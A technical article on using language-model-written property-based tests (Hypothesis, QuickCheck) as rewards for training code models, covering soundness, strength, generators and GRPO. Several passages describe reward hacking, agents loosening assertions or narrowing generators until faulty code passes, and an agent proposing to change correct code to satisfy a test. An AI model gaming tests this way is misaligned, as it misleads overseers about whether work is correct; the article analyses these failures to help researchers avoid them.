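# Property-based tests written by language models as reward signals for code

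## How a property-based test becomes a reward

In property-based testing, a tester states a rule that every correct program must obey, such as that a sorting program's output is in ascending order, and a library runs the program on many generated inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Programmers have used this method since 2000, mostly to find bugs. A large language model can now write both the rule and the code that generates the inputs, and the test result can then serve as the reward for training another model to write better programs. The reliability of this reward depends on the rule the first model writes.

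Testers call the rule a *property* and the code that draws the inputs a *generator*. Together they make a property-based test. The program being tested is the *candidate program*.

### The rule, the inputs and the verdict

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the formal version. Let *f* be a program that takes inputs from a set *X*. Let *pre* be the *precondition*, the condition that an input must meet for the property to apply to it, and let *P* be the property. The tester would like to know whether

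$$\forall x \in X:\; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

or in words, whether every input that meets the precondition gives an output that stands in the right relation to it. *X* is usually far too large to go through, so the test draws a sample of inputs and checks those. The part of the test that evaluates *P* on each input and output, normally an assertion, is the *oracle*. An input on which the assertion fails is a counterexample.

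A property-based test can prove that a program breaks a property by finding one counterexample, but it can miss faults on inputs that the generator never drew. If each independently drawn input has a 1% chance of exposing a fault, a run of 100 inputs misses it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Take a function `factorize(N)`, which must return the prime factors of *N* in order, with repeats, so that 12 gives [2, 2, 3]. The precondition is that *N* is a whole number of at least 2. The complete property has three parts: every element of the list is prime, the product of the elements is *N*, and the list is sorted. In Hypothesis, the main Python library for such tests, it looks like this:

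```python
import math
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def is_prime(p):
    return p > 1 and all(p % d for d in range(2, math.isqrt(p) + 1))

@given(st.integers(min_value=2, max_value=10_000))
def test_factorize(n):
    factors = factorize(n)
    assert math.prod(factors) == n
    assert all(is_prime(p) for p in factors)
    assert factors == sorted(factors)
```

The `@given` line attaches the generator, which Hypothesis calls a *strategy*. This one draws whole numbers from 2 to 10,000, so every input meets the precondition. The three assertions are the oracle. The test checks the product first so that a wrong answer containing an enormous number fails before the slow primality check.

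Only one list can pass all three checks for a given *N*. By the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, a whole number above 1 is the product of only one collection of primes, counting repeats, and that collection has only one ascending order. All three checks are necessary. For 12, [3, 4] would pass without the primality check, [2, 3] or even the empty list would pass without the product check, and [3, 2, 2] would pass without the sorting check.

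The test contains no factorisation. The tester only needs to recognise a correct answer, not produce one, which is much of the method's appeal. Claessen and Hughes (2000) observed in *QuickCheck* that checking an output often takes much less work than computing it.

### QuickCheck, Hypothesis and shrinking

Property-based testing began with QuickCheck, a single module of about 300 lines for the functional language Haskell. Claessen and Hughes's first example was `reverse`, which reverses the order of a list. They wrote down three laws: a list of one element is its own reverse; the reverse of two joined lists is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first; and reversing a list twice restores the original. The first two laws determine the function uniquely, as the three parts do for `factorize`. The third is much weaker, because a program that returns its input unchanged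 also satisfies it.

Some laws hold only under a condition, such as the law that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it ordered. QuickCheck discarded inputs that failed the condition and drew new ones, up to 1,000 by default. If it reached that limit, it reported how many qualifying inputs it had tested. Hypothesis does the same through its `assume()` function. Since a release in January 2026, Hypothesis (2026) stops drawing once there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would qualify. The Hypothesis tutorial warns against returning early from the test when an input does not qualify, because the library then counts a pass even though no assertion ran. This wastes some effort when the goal is to find bugs, but in a reward it would give candidate programs credit for tests that checked nothing.

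David MacIver brought the idea to Python with Hypothesis, a library that built on QuickCheck but fitted Python's conventions and testing tools (MacIver, 2015, *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*). By default it draws 100 inputs per test, which, according to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, balances running time against the chance of missing a bug. According to the same page, tens of thousands of inputs are quite reasonable for one-off tests, and some new bugs in SymPy, an algebra package, surfaced only after several million.

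Random counterexamples tend to be large and messy, so these libraries *shrink* them by looking for a smaller input that still fails. In QuickCheck, shrinking started as a user's extension that needed separate instructions for each type of data. MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* that Hypothesis avoids this by recording the sequence of random choices behind the failing input, then running the same generator on shorter and simpler sequences. The generator could therefore have produced any shrunk input at random, and if the generator respects the precondition, so does the shrunk input. Hypothesis's documentation shows a run on a deliberately false property, that a list of integers contains only zeros. The first counterexample has four elements, including −1198601713. Hypothesis shrinks the list to that single element, then to [−128], [32] and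 finally [1].

Shrinking is mostly wasted time for a pass-or-fail reward because the first counterexample already determines the score, so a trainer can switch shrinking off. It is worth the time when the counterexample goes back to a model as a hint for repairing the program.

### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score (the *reward*), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The obvious way to score code is to run it. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found execution to be the most faithful reward for code generation wherever a compiler or tests can supply it. To train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used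 a compiler to check answers to programming-contest problems against predefined test cases. The developers avoided scoring answers with a second neural network because they had seen models exploit such scorers in large-scale training by earning high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

The usual execution reward is 1 if the program gives the expected output on every test input and 0 otherwise (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*). A property-based test can replace those stored outputs. The candidate program then gets 1 if it satisfies the property on every drawn input, and 0 if it crashes or the test finds a counterexample. For a fair comparison, all candidates should be tested on the same inputs, which a fixed random seed largely ensures. Two Hypothesis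 defaults also need changing. Hypothesis replays counterexamples saved from earlier runs, which would make a candidate's inputs depend on which candidates were tested before it, and its time limit of 200 milliseconds can fail a correct but slow program.

The reward still has to become an instruction to the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each task the model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then computes an *advantage*, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

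$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (word fragment) of answer *i* gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group mean estimates how well the model normally does on the task; older methods trained a separate network to estimate this. *OR Else* (2026) notes small differences between implementations in the tiny constant that keeps the denominator above zero and in the convention for the standard deviation, whose population form divides by *G*.

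The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all eight programs for a task pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are zero and the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets all the advantages to zero, which leaves the model unchanged. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which used an execution reward to train a model to write database queries, notes that such a group still uses the computing time of a full round of generation.

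How often this happens depends on the pass rate. If each program passes with probability *p*, the chance of a uniform group is, as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out,

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight programs, the chance that all eight get the same reward is less than 1% if each program has a 50% chance of passing, 43% if each has a 90% chance, and 92% if each has a 99% chance. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of all-correct groups keeps rising during training. It discards uniform groups, in which every program gets the same reward, and samples more tasks until the batch is full.

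That filter suits tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it cannot distinguish them from tasks with a bad test. A property that no program can fail produces eight passes, and one that no program can satisfy produces eight failures, so the filter would drop both tasks without showing why. When a group's results are nearly uniform, their standard deviation is small, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by it inflates the advantages. One wrong verdict that differs from the other seven therefore pushes the model harder than the same mistake would in an evenly split group.

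### What a property offers over an example test

The usual alternative to a property-based test is an *example test*, which states one input and the exact output expected, as in `assert factorize(12) == [2, 2, 3]`. MacIver's essay *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019) describes it as a single concrete scenario. An example test is easy to write and read, but a program can pass it for the wrong reason, such as by returning [2, 2, 3] for every input. More examples help, but each one needs a trusted output. Producing a hundred of these usually requires a *reference solution*, a program already taken to be correct, and new training tasks often come without one.

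Xu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a reward that used generated inputs but no trusted outputs. The model wrote the test inputs, all the candidate programs ran on them, and each program's reward was the share of inputs on which it agreed with the majority. Of the programs that agreed with the majority on at most half the inputs, more than 91% were wrong. Full agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness. Among programs that matched the majority on every input, 44.2% were wrong for the smaller model and 51.9% for the larger. Programs written by the same model share bugs, and a majority vote cannot expose a bug that most of the programs have. A property can expose such a bug because it checks each program against the specification instead of the other candidates.

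A property is harder to write correctly than an example test because it has to hold for every input, including ones the writer didn't think of, while an example test has to be right about only one.

### Three demands on a reward property

The test must first be *valid*, meaning that it runs without errors of its own. If a model writes the `factorize` test but forgets to define `is_prime`, the test crashes on any program that passes the product check, so every program scores 0, even a correct one.

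The property must be *sound*, meaning that every correct program satisfies it. "Every factor is smaller than *N*" holds for 12 but fails for 7, whose only prime factor is 7. A reward based on this property would mark correct programs as wrong, an error called a *false reject*. Unsound properties are not rare. Naziri and colleagues cite an earlier result for Proptest-AI, a tool that prompts a model for properties of Python library functions. In its best configuration, with GPT-4, only 41.74% of the tests ran without error and passed on the library.

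The property must also be *strong*, meaning that it rejects many wrong programs. "Every element divides *N*" is true of all correct answers, but it also accepts [2], [12] and the empty list. Rewarding a wrong program is a *false accept*. Suppose half of a model's attempts at `factorize` are correct, but the property is so weak that 99 in 100 attempts pass. By the formula for uniform groups, 92% of groups of eight then provide no training signal, compared with fewer than 1% under the complete property. In the remaining groups, wrong programs that pass get the same reward as correct ones. Some models write much stronger properties than others. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models released between November 2025 and April 2026 to write property-based tests for Python libraries with planted bugs. The tests caught between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the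 model. These measurements come from testing existing libraries, not from training.

People make the same mistakes. The front page of the Hypothesis documentation shows a test for a sorting function that draws lists of integers and floating-point numbers, then checks that the input and output contain the same set of values and that each element is no greater than the next. Floating-point numbers include NaN, the marker for an undefined result, and every comparison with NaN is false, so no sorting program can pass on a list that contains NaN and anything else. A similar test a few pages later, in the tutorial, excludes NaN from the generator. Excluding NaN would make the front-page test sound, but the test would still miss a sort that drops duplicates, because a set ignores how often a value occurs. Jing and colleagues introduce their benchmark with that bug, in a quicksort that loses elements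 equal to its pivot, and their property catches it by comparing the counts as well.

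## Asking a model for properties

A model can base a property on the problem statement, the documentation, other code that calls the function, existing tests or the program itself. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) sorted 83 studies by this source, which they define as whatever one would point to when defending a verdict. The source was a written description of the intended behaviour in 35 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, and only what the model had learned in training in another 17. They group existing tests with the code because the studies used both as a record of what the program currently does, including its faults.

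When properties serve as a reward, the material the model derives them from matters more than the wording of the prompt. A new training task usually comes with a problem statement but no trusted code, so the only program the model can read is the candidate, which may be wrong.

### Reading the rule off the program

Suppose a candidate version of `factorize` drops repeated factors, so that 12 gives [2, 3]. A model that sees this program while writing properties may conclude that no factor should appear twice. The faulty candidate then passes, every correct program fails on 12, and training pushes the model being trained towards dropping repeated factors. Even a harmless property based on one candidate makes a poor reward, because GRPO compares the programs in a group with each other and they all need the same test.

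Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code misleads a test writer. They studied ordinary unit tests rather than properties. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three sets of Python tasks, and kept wrong programs that failed at most half of the reference tests. The models' tests detected 25% of the faults when written before the code and about 14% when written after it, where asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference.

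Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, looked at tests that actively protect a fault. They took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and made 60,780 *mutants*, copies of the changed code with one small artificial fault each. They kept the mutants that passed the project's own tests but that some model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the old code and the faulty new code, never the correct version, and had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code:

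| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

"Invalid" has a broader meaning here than in the previous section. Only 5.2% of the invalid tests failed to load. The rest ran but failed on correct code as well as faulty code.

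There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so the default call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that the call should raise an error. Part of the imbalance arises because many test generators accept a test only if it passes on the code the model was given. When that code is faulty, an accepted test can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues also kept the attempts that were still failing after six turns.

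The exact shares come from one small model writing regression tests, and artificial faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. But the acceptance rule would have the same effect on properties from any model. As a reward, a test that enforces a fault is worse than a weak test because it gives 1 to the faulty program and 0 to the correct one, while a weak test only fails to distinguish the two.

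### When the code is the right source

Regression testing instead aims to detect when a later edit changes behaviour that people already rely on, so it is reasonable to take the expected behaviour from the current program. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (Bauer, Glock and Pinzger, 2026) derives properties from Java code without a language model. Its tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a method on symbols instead of actual values. For each path through the method, the tool records the condition on the inputs that leads down that path, a formula for the returned value, and formulas for any stored fields that change. It then turns the condition into an input generator and the formulas into assertions.

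Their example is a bank account's `withdraw` method, which checks whether the amount is greater than the balance. One path covers the case where the two are equal, and its property requires the new balance to be the old one minus the amount. If a later edit changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", this property fails, but the example's conventional tests still pass even though they exercise every branch.

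On EqBench, a collection of 1,256 mostly arithmetic methods, the tool produced usable properties for 82.0% of methods. Its full test suites, which also include conventional tests, detected 63.8% of mutants, compared with 55.2% for EvoSuite, a conventional test generator. On 11 ordinary Java projects, the tool produced usable properties for only 2.8% of methods and detected 48.6% of mutants, compared with 50.9% for EvoSuite. It handles only simple parameter types and strings, and most of the properties it generated failed because of broken string generators.

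Bauer and colleagues warn that properties derived from existing code also encode its faults, and they advise developers to check each property against the intended behaviour. Such properties work well as a reward when the task is to preserve behaviour, as in speeding up a function or translating it into another language, because the original program serves as the reference solution. They are a bad choice when the task is to write the program in the first place.

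### Specification first, code second

When a model derives properties from a problem statement, the statement's completeness limits the properties it can write. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write tests from different information. Each task was a small Python function with a short request, such as one to parse ranges like "2-5", and a longer specification covering malformed input and other edge cases. With the specification as a plain paragraph, the model's tests caught 27 of 30 bugs. When it planned its tests case by case without the specification, they caught 2. When the specification was split into rules, with one test per rule, they caught all 30.

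Tests based on the specification also never failed a correct program, while tests based on the short request failed 33% of correct programs. A property-based generator working without the specification caught 28 of the 30 bugs, but it also asserted requirements that the specification did not contain. A property that catches bugs may therefore still be unsuitable as a reward, because an invented requirement can also fail correct programs. The study used its tests as feedback for repairing code, not as a training reward.

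Reading the program can still help find inputs that might break it. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. One agent saw only the code. The other had to write a first list of properties from the requirements before opening the code. It could then use the code to choose inputs and add properties, but not to decide what was correct. The researchers required this order because, in spot checks, the agent's tests had followed the implementation closely even when it had the requirements. Both agents used Claude Opus 5. So did the reviewer, which grouped their failing tests into 169 distinct bugs without knowing which agent had written each test.

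The two agents found 70 bugs in common. The requirements-first agent found another 56, and the code-only agent found another 43. In a photo-sharing application, for instance, following a public account should take effect immediately. The requirements-first agent tried this from six starting situations and found that it failed if a request was still pending from when the account was private. The code-only agent found that an events application checked a username as typed but stored a normalised version of it, so some people could register but not log in. No product requirement mentions normalisation, and the bug is visible only when one compares two parts of the code.

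One bug that both agents found is especially relevant to rewards. In a chat application, the requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove someone of equal rank. The code implemented this rule in two places. The server allowed the removal, but a separate flag hid the button for it. The code-only test checked only that the two agreed. The test correctly failed, but the agent then proposed changing the server to match the flag, which would have satisfied the test and broken the requirement. A reward based on agreement would be the same for that repair as for the correct one.

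### Kinds of property and their blind spots

The prompt should also suggest kinds of properties to look for. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give their agent a list that includes invariants, round trips, comparisons between implementations and metamorphic relations. A test can also contain a small model of the specification and compute the expected answer from it.

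An *invariant* is a condition on a single output, such as "every element is prime". It misses any wrong output that meets the condition. One example in the agent's prompt is `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`. A sort that drops duplicates passes this test, and it also passes the sorting test on the Hypothesis front page.

A *round trip* applies an operation, undoes it and checks that the original value comes back. Maaz and colleagues' agent used one to test a function, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, that splits a dictionary into chunks of a given size. The test merged the chunks and compared the result with the original. This exposed a real bug in which the function kept returning the first chunk. But a version that ignored the requested size and returned the whole dictionary as one chunk would have passed. Round trips miss faults that lose no information, as well as pairs of faults that cancel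 out.

*Comparison with another implementation* can check a result exactly without a stored answer. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of a PostgreSQL function that returns the *n*-th value in a range of rows. The test uses a different function to collect the same range into an array, then looks up element *n*. For one range, the array held a value where the function returned nothing. Such a test misses any fault that the two implementations share, and when they differ, it does not show which is wrong. Shared faults are a particular worry if one model writes both versions, as in the majority votes of Xu and colleagues.

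A *metamorphic relation* connects the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. For whole numbers *a* and *b* of at least 2, factorising *a* × *b* should give the factors of *a* and *b* merged into one sorted list. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right factors, but a program that always returns the empty list passes. In general, the check misses any fault that affects both runs consistently. For example, one test in Naziri and colleagues' study requires the job scheduler cronie to treat "@weekly" and its longhand "0 0 * * 0" alike, so a scheduler that ran both an hour late would pass.

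A test can use a *model of the specification* to compute the expected answer. For another cronie test, the agent wrote a 92-line Python version of the scheduling rules in the manual and compared its scheduled run times with the program's. The comparison showed that a job meant to run every second day, counting from Sunday, also ran on a Monday. This method misses a fault when the model and the program contain the same misreading of the specification, and a mistake in the model alone makes correct programs fail. For a short programming exercise, a complete model amounts to a solution, so a trainer who has one could use it directly as the reference.

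For a library with just one or two entry points, the prompt also suggests testing only that valid input does not cause a crash. That is reasonable for finding bugs, but a reward based on this test accepts any program that returns something.

Naziri and colleagues labelled a sample of 500 tests that an agent had written with Claude Opus 5. About 54% checked a condition on a single outcome, such as whether it matched an expected answer that the test computed. Metamorphic relations made up 21%, comparisons 19% and round trips 3.5%. For 78% of all the tests, documentation stated the property.

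Different kinds of properties miss different errors, so a reward should usually combine several kinds. The complete property for `factorize`, for example, combines a round trip (the product check) with an invariant (the primality check).

### One prompt, two prompts or an agent

The simplest method is to ask for the properties and the test code in one prompt. Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues did this in *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) for nine Python programs that control or simulate physical devices. Their prompt contained a description of the system, its code, at least one unit test and an instruction to extract properties first. A small Gemini 2.0 model produced 25 properties. The researchers compared these with 19 hand-written properties and found 18 matches, which covered 94% of the hand-written properties and 72% of the model's.

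These figures seem too high. Three of the 18 matches had different wording, and at least one of those also differed in meaning. The hand-written rule forbids heating when the room is warm, while the model's rule requires heating when the room is cold. A heater that never switches off satisfies the model's rule but breaks the hand-written one. Counting only the 15 exact matches lowers the figures to 79% and 60%. But three of the model's extra properties were useful rules that people had overlooked, and the model missed only one hand-written property, which concerned a point that the program's documentation left out.

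In a two-prompt method, the model first lists properties in plain language, then writes tests that check them. Agents may also benefit from stating the rule before writing the code. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that first wrote a semi-formal specification found 63.2% of 90 historical bugs at Google over five runs, 9.8 percentage points more than agents without that step. According to Shukla and colleagues, these agents inferred the specification from the code, so the gain is weak evidence about whether such a specification would be sound when the candidate code is faulty.

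An agent can also run its tests and respond to the results. The agent of Maaz and colleagues is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and works in six steps:

1. It determines whether its target is a module, a file or a single function.
2. It reads the target's documentation, function signatures and source code.
3. It proposes properties, but only ones that the code claims to have in its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. It also reads the callers to learn which inputs the target expects.
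4. It writes the properties as Hypothesis tests. If a generator cannot cover all valid inputs without also drawing invalid ones, the agent should leave some valid inputs out.
5. It runs the tests. For each failure it asks whether the failure is reproducible, whether the input is realistic and whether the code really claims the property. If the answers point to a false alarm, it goes back to step 4. For each pass, it checks that the test exercises the property at all.
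6. It reports the remaining failures, each with the test, the failing input, a short script to reproduce the problem and, where the repair is easy, a patch.

In NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, the agent noticed that the `wald` function draws from a distribution with only positive values. It tested the function with very large means and found negative samples. NumPy's maintainers merged a fix.

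Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages and obtained 984 bug reports. They had the same model score the reports, then sampled 50 from the top 80%. Two of the researchers independently judged each sampled report. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, they accepted 56% of the sample as real bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). If two specialists who can see the code disagree this often about whether a failure is a bug, a model will not judge it reliably either.

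The 56% covers only tests that failed and that the agent then decided to report, so it doesn't measure what share of the agent's properties were sound. It also depends on the programs being tested. Popular libraries are mostly correct, so a failed test is more likely to mean a bad property there than among candidate programs, half of which might be wrong.

### Two misreadings of intent

Some of the false alarms came from plausible guesses about what a programmer had meant. The `LookupDict` class in the `requests` library inherits from Python's `dict`. The agent inferred from this and the class's name that it should behave like a dictionary, but it doesn't. A user had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work that way.

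The other case involves the `dateutil` library, which can calculate the date of Easter by three methods. The agent tested the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April, which the software read as a Friday, and the Orthodox method returned 5 May. The agent reported both as errors. But both dates are the same Sunday, because the Julian calendar will by then be 16 days behind the modern one, and Orthodox Easter can fall in May. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing.

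The test printed in the Easter report has a second defect. It cannot fail, whatever date the function returns, because its assertions are inside a block that catches and ignores every exception, including Python's assertion failures. As a reward, it would be a vacuous property, giving full marks even to a function that crashed on every call. The agent's instructions included a check for meaningless passes, but that check did not apply here because the test was reported as a failure.

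### Revising tests until they pass

Running the tests seems to remove some bad properties. With Claude Opus 5, Naziri and colleagues judged 9 of 30 sampled failures from this agent to be genuine, compared with 4 of 30 from a two-prompt writer that never ran its tests. The samples are too small to confirm a difference.

Revision can remove good properties in the same way. When a test fails, either the program or the test is wrong, and the agent has to guess which. If it blames the test, it may loosen the assertion or narrow the generator until the program passes. This repairs an unsound property if the program is correct, but hides the bug if the program is faulty. Naziri and colleagues saw a mild form of this with a PyTorch function that rearranges the elements of an array. The agent reported that the function failed when a call listed no dimensions, but its final test never tried such an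 input, so the test alone would have missed the bug.

Etemadi and colleagues designed their tool to go further by returning every kind of error to the model, including failed assertions, and repeating until all the tests pass or it reaches a limit. They switched this loop off in their experiments, so its effect is unknown. With a faulty program, the loop would apply the same criterion as the acceptance rule that Charoosaei and colleagues studied.

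Konstantinou and colleagues let models repair only compilation errors, which concern the test's own code and carry no information about the program's answers. In their benchmark prompt, Jing and colleagues forbid the agent to read the library's source while deriving tests and tell it to save every test, whether it passes or fails. A trainer can apply the same rules by having the model write properties from the problem statement before any candidate program exists, then letting it fix missing imports and syntax errors but not failed assertions. A failed assertion should count against the property only when there is independent reason to trust the program that failed it.

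## Writing generators that reach the faulty inputs

A sound and strong property will still reward a wrong program if the generator never draws an input on which the program fails. For example, the version of `factorize` that drops repeated factors returns [2, 3] for 12, and the complete property rejects this answer because the product is 6. But a model might generate the test's inputs by multiplying distinct primes, which is a natural way to get numbers with known factors. That generator never draws 12 or any other number with a repeated prime factor, so the faulty program passes every run and earns full reward.

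If a generator covers only some of the inputs that meet the precondition, the test cannot try the rest. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) points out that such a test checks a different property, one with a stricter precondition. Here that property is "`factorize` works on products of distinct primes", which the faulty program satisfies. A generator that also draws invalid inputs, such as 0 or 1, can cause the opposite error, because correct programs may fail on them. Maaz and colleagues' rule is to miss valid inputs rather than draw invalid ones. This suits bug hunting, where every false alarm takes up somebody's time. In a reward, it reduces false rejects but increases false accepts.

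### Building inputs in Hypothesis

These four generators all draw valid inputs for `factorize`:

```python
# Built-in strategy with bounds
any_n = st.integers(min_value=2, max_value=10_000)

# map: transform every draw
squares = st.integers(2, 100).map(lambda k: k * k)

# filter: keep only draws that meet a condition
non_primes = any_n.filter(lambda n: not is_prime(n))

# composite: let one draw depend on another
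@st.composite
def with_repeat(draw):
    d = draw(st.integers(2, 100))
    m = draw(st.integers(1, 10_000 // (d * d)))
    return d * d * m
```

The first two methods discard nothing, since every draw is usable. A filter discards values that fail its condition, although Hypothesis can often rewrite a simple condition to sample suitable values directly (*Adapting strategies*). Otherwise, it draws again when a value fails. The code in *Rejection Sampling in Hypothesis* (2021) makes three attempts, then marks the whole test case as invalid. A filter that keeps half of all values should therefore invalidate one test case in eight. Sample output in Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* shows a similar rate for a filter that keeps even integers, with 100 passing test cases and 12 invalid ones.

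The `with_repeat` generator needs `@st.composite` because the largest allowed `m` depends on `d`. Built-in strategies draw each value separately, so a constraint between inputs usually requires a custom generator, as Naziri and colleagues note. `with_repeat` also discards nothing. Every number it returns has a repeated prime factor, and it can return every such number up to 10,000. `any_n | with_repeat()` mixes these numbers with ordinary ones.

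The last option, `assume()`, goes inside the test and abandons the whole test case when a condition fails. Hypothesis does not count abandoned cases towards the number of inputs requested, so a test that assumes its integer is even runs about 200 times to get 100 usable inputs. If a share *q* of draws qualifies, each usable input takes 1/*q* attempts on average, and *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* warns that this number can grow exponentially with the size of the input. For example, if a function requires a sorted list, ten different numbers in random order are sorted on average once in 10!, or about 3.6 million, attempts, while `.map(sorted)` gives a sorted list every time. `assume()` also skews the sample, because nearly all the lists that pass are very short.

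The better model-written generators build valid inputs directly. One test that Naziri and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 5 checks a JAX function that averages values over groups of devices, where each device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of lists almost never meets this requirement. The model's generator drew a group label for each device and grouped the devices by label, which always produces a valid input. A test for the Clang compiler needed alignments that were powers of two, so the generator drew an exponent and computed the power.

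Some of the same tests use `assume()` in a way that would be dangerous in a reward. The PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, and the Clang test discards any program that fails to compile. Naziri and colleagues point out that neither test can therefore detect when valid input is wrongly rejected. If a `factorize` test similarly discarded every input on which the candidate program raises an error, a program that handles numbers up to 100 and raises an error on everything else would earn full reward. Training would then reinforce giving up on hard inputs. To prevent this, conditions in `assume()` should depend only on the input.

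### The chance of catching a fault

Let *p* be the probability that one drawn input exposes a given fault. One draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So the chance of catching it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each draw triggers a fault with probability *p*, 200 draws have about an 87% chance of catching it when *p* = 0.01 but only an 18% chance when *p* = 0.001. A program with the rarer fault would get full reward in 82% of runs. For small *p*, a 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 3/*p* draws, which is 300 for the first fault and 3,000 for the second.

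Hypothesis draws 100 inputs per test by default, according to its *Configuring test settings* page. Jing and colleagues give the default as 200, which Hypothesis documentation from years ago shows was correct then. With 100 draws, the chances above fall to 63% and 10%.

For the program that drops repeats, `any_n` is more than adequate. Of the 9,999 whole numbers from 2 to 10,000, 3,917 have a repeated prime factor. If each number is equally likely, *p* is 0.39 and ten draws catch the fault more than 99% of the time. A generator that multiplies distinct primes never produces a repeated factor, so *p* is 0 however many draws are made.

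Other faults are harder to hit. A common way to factorise *n* is to try each divisor *d* in turn while *d* × *d* ≤ *n*, dividing out any factors found, and treat whatever remains as prime. If the programmer writes < instead of ≤, the program fails only when the largest prime factor occurs exactly twice. For 18, it returns [2, 9]. There are 296 such numbers up to 10,000, so the probability *p* that a random input exposes the fault is about 0.03. A test with 100 inputs drawn uniformly from this range catches the fault 95% of the time, but one with 20 inputs, which a trainer might choose to save time, catches it only 45% of the time.

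The formula is an approximation, because Hypothesis doesn't draw values independently or uniformly. It tries to avoid values it has already drawn, which helps a little. According to the Hypothesis project, a February 2024 release made it better at this. Since January 2026 it has also drawn powers of two more often. Every power of two from 4 upwards exposes the program that drops repeats, but 4 is the only one that exposes the program with the wrong comparison. So *p* has to be the probability that the generator used will draw an input that reveals the fault, which can differ a lot from the share of valid inputs that reveal it.

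Since April 2025, according to its *Changelog*, Hypothesis has also departed from uniform drawing by sometimes using constants from the program's source code as inputs. This helps catch candidates that hard-code special cases, but it can make comparisons unfair, because two candidates can face different inputs even with the same random seed. A trainer who wants identical inputs can draw a list once, store it and run every candidate on it.

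Changing the distribution of inputs can be more efficient than drawing more of them. In *Tuning Random Generators*, Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) automatically adjusted the probabilities inside generators before testing, to make the inputs more varied and more often valid. On their benchmarks, the tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. *PROGRESS* (2026), a tool for Java, instead uses preconditions and property violations to steer the search during testing. Steering is better suited to finding bugs than to scoring candidates, because it gives each candidate different inputs.

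Fuzzers, which generate inputs in bulk to provoke crashes, could also supply inputs for property-based tests. On two compilers and PostgreSQL, the tests that Opus 5 wrote for Naziri and colleagues reached 73% to 85% as many code branches in 12 hours as the best fuzzer did. The comparison favours the fuzzers somewhat, because the model's tests targeted only 30 features of each program. Naziri and colleagues suggest using the fuzzer to generate inputs and the model to write properties, but they did not try this.

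### How well models do on PBT-Bench

PBT-Bench, which Jing and colleagues published in May 2026, measures how well models write properties and generators together. It has 100 problems across 40 Python libraries, with 365 injected bugs. A language model proposed the bugs and people reviewed them. Each bug breaks a documented rule, lies at least two calls below the functions that users call, and leaves the library's own tests passing.

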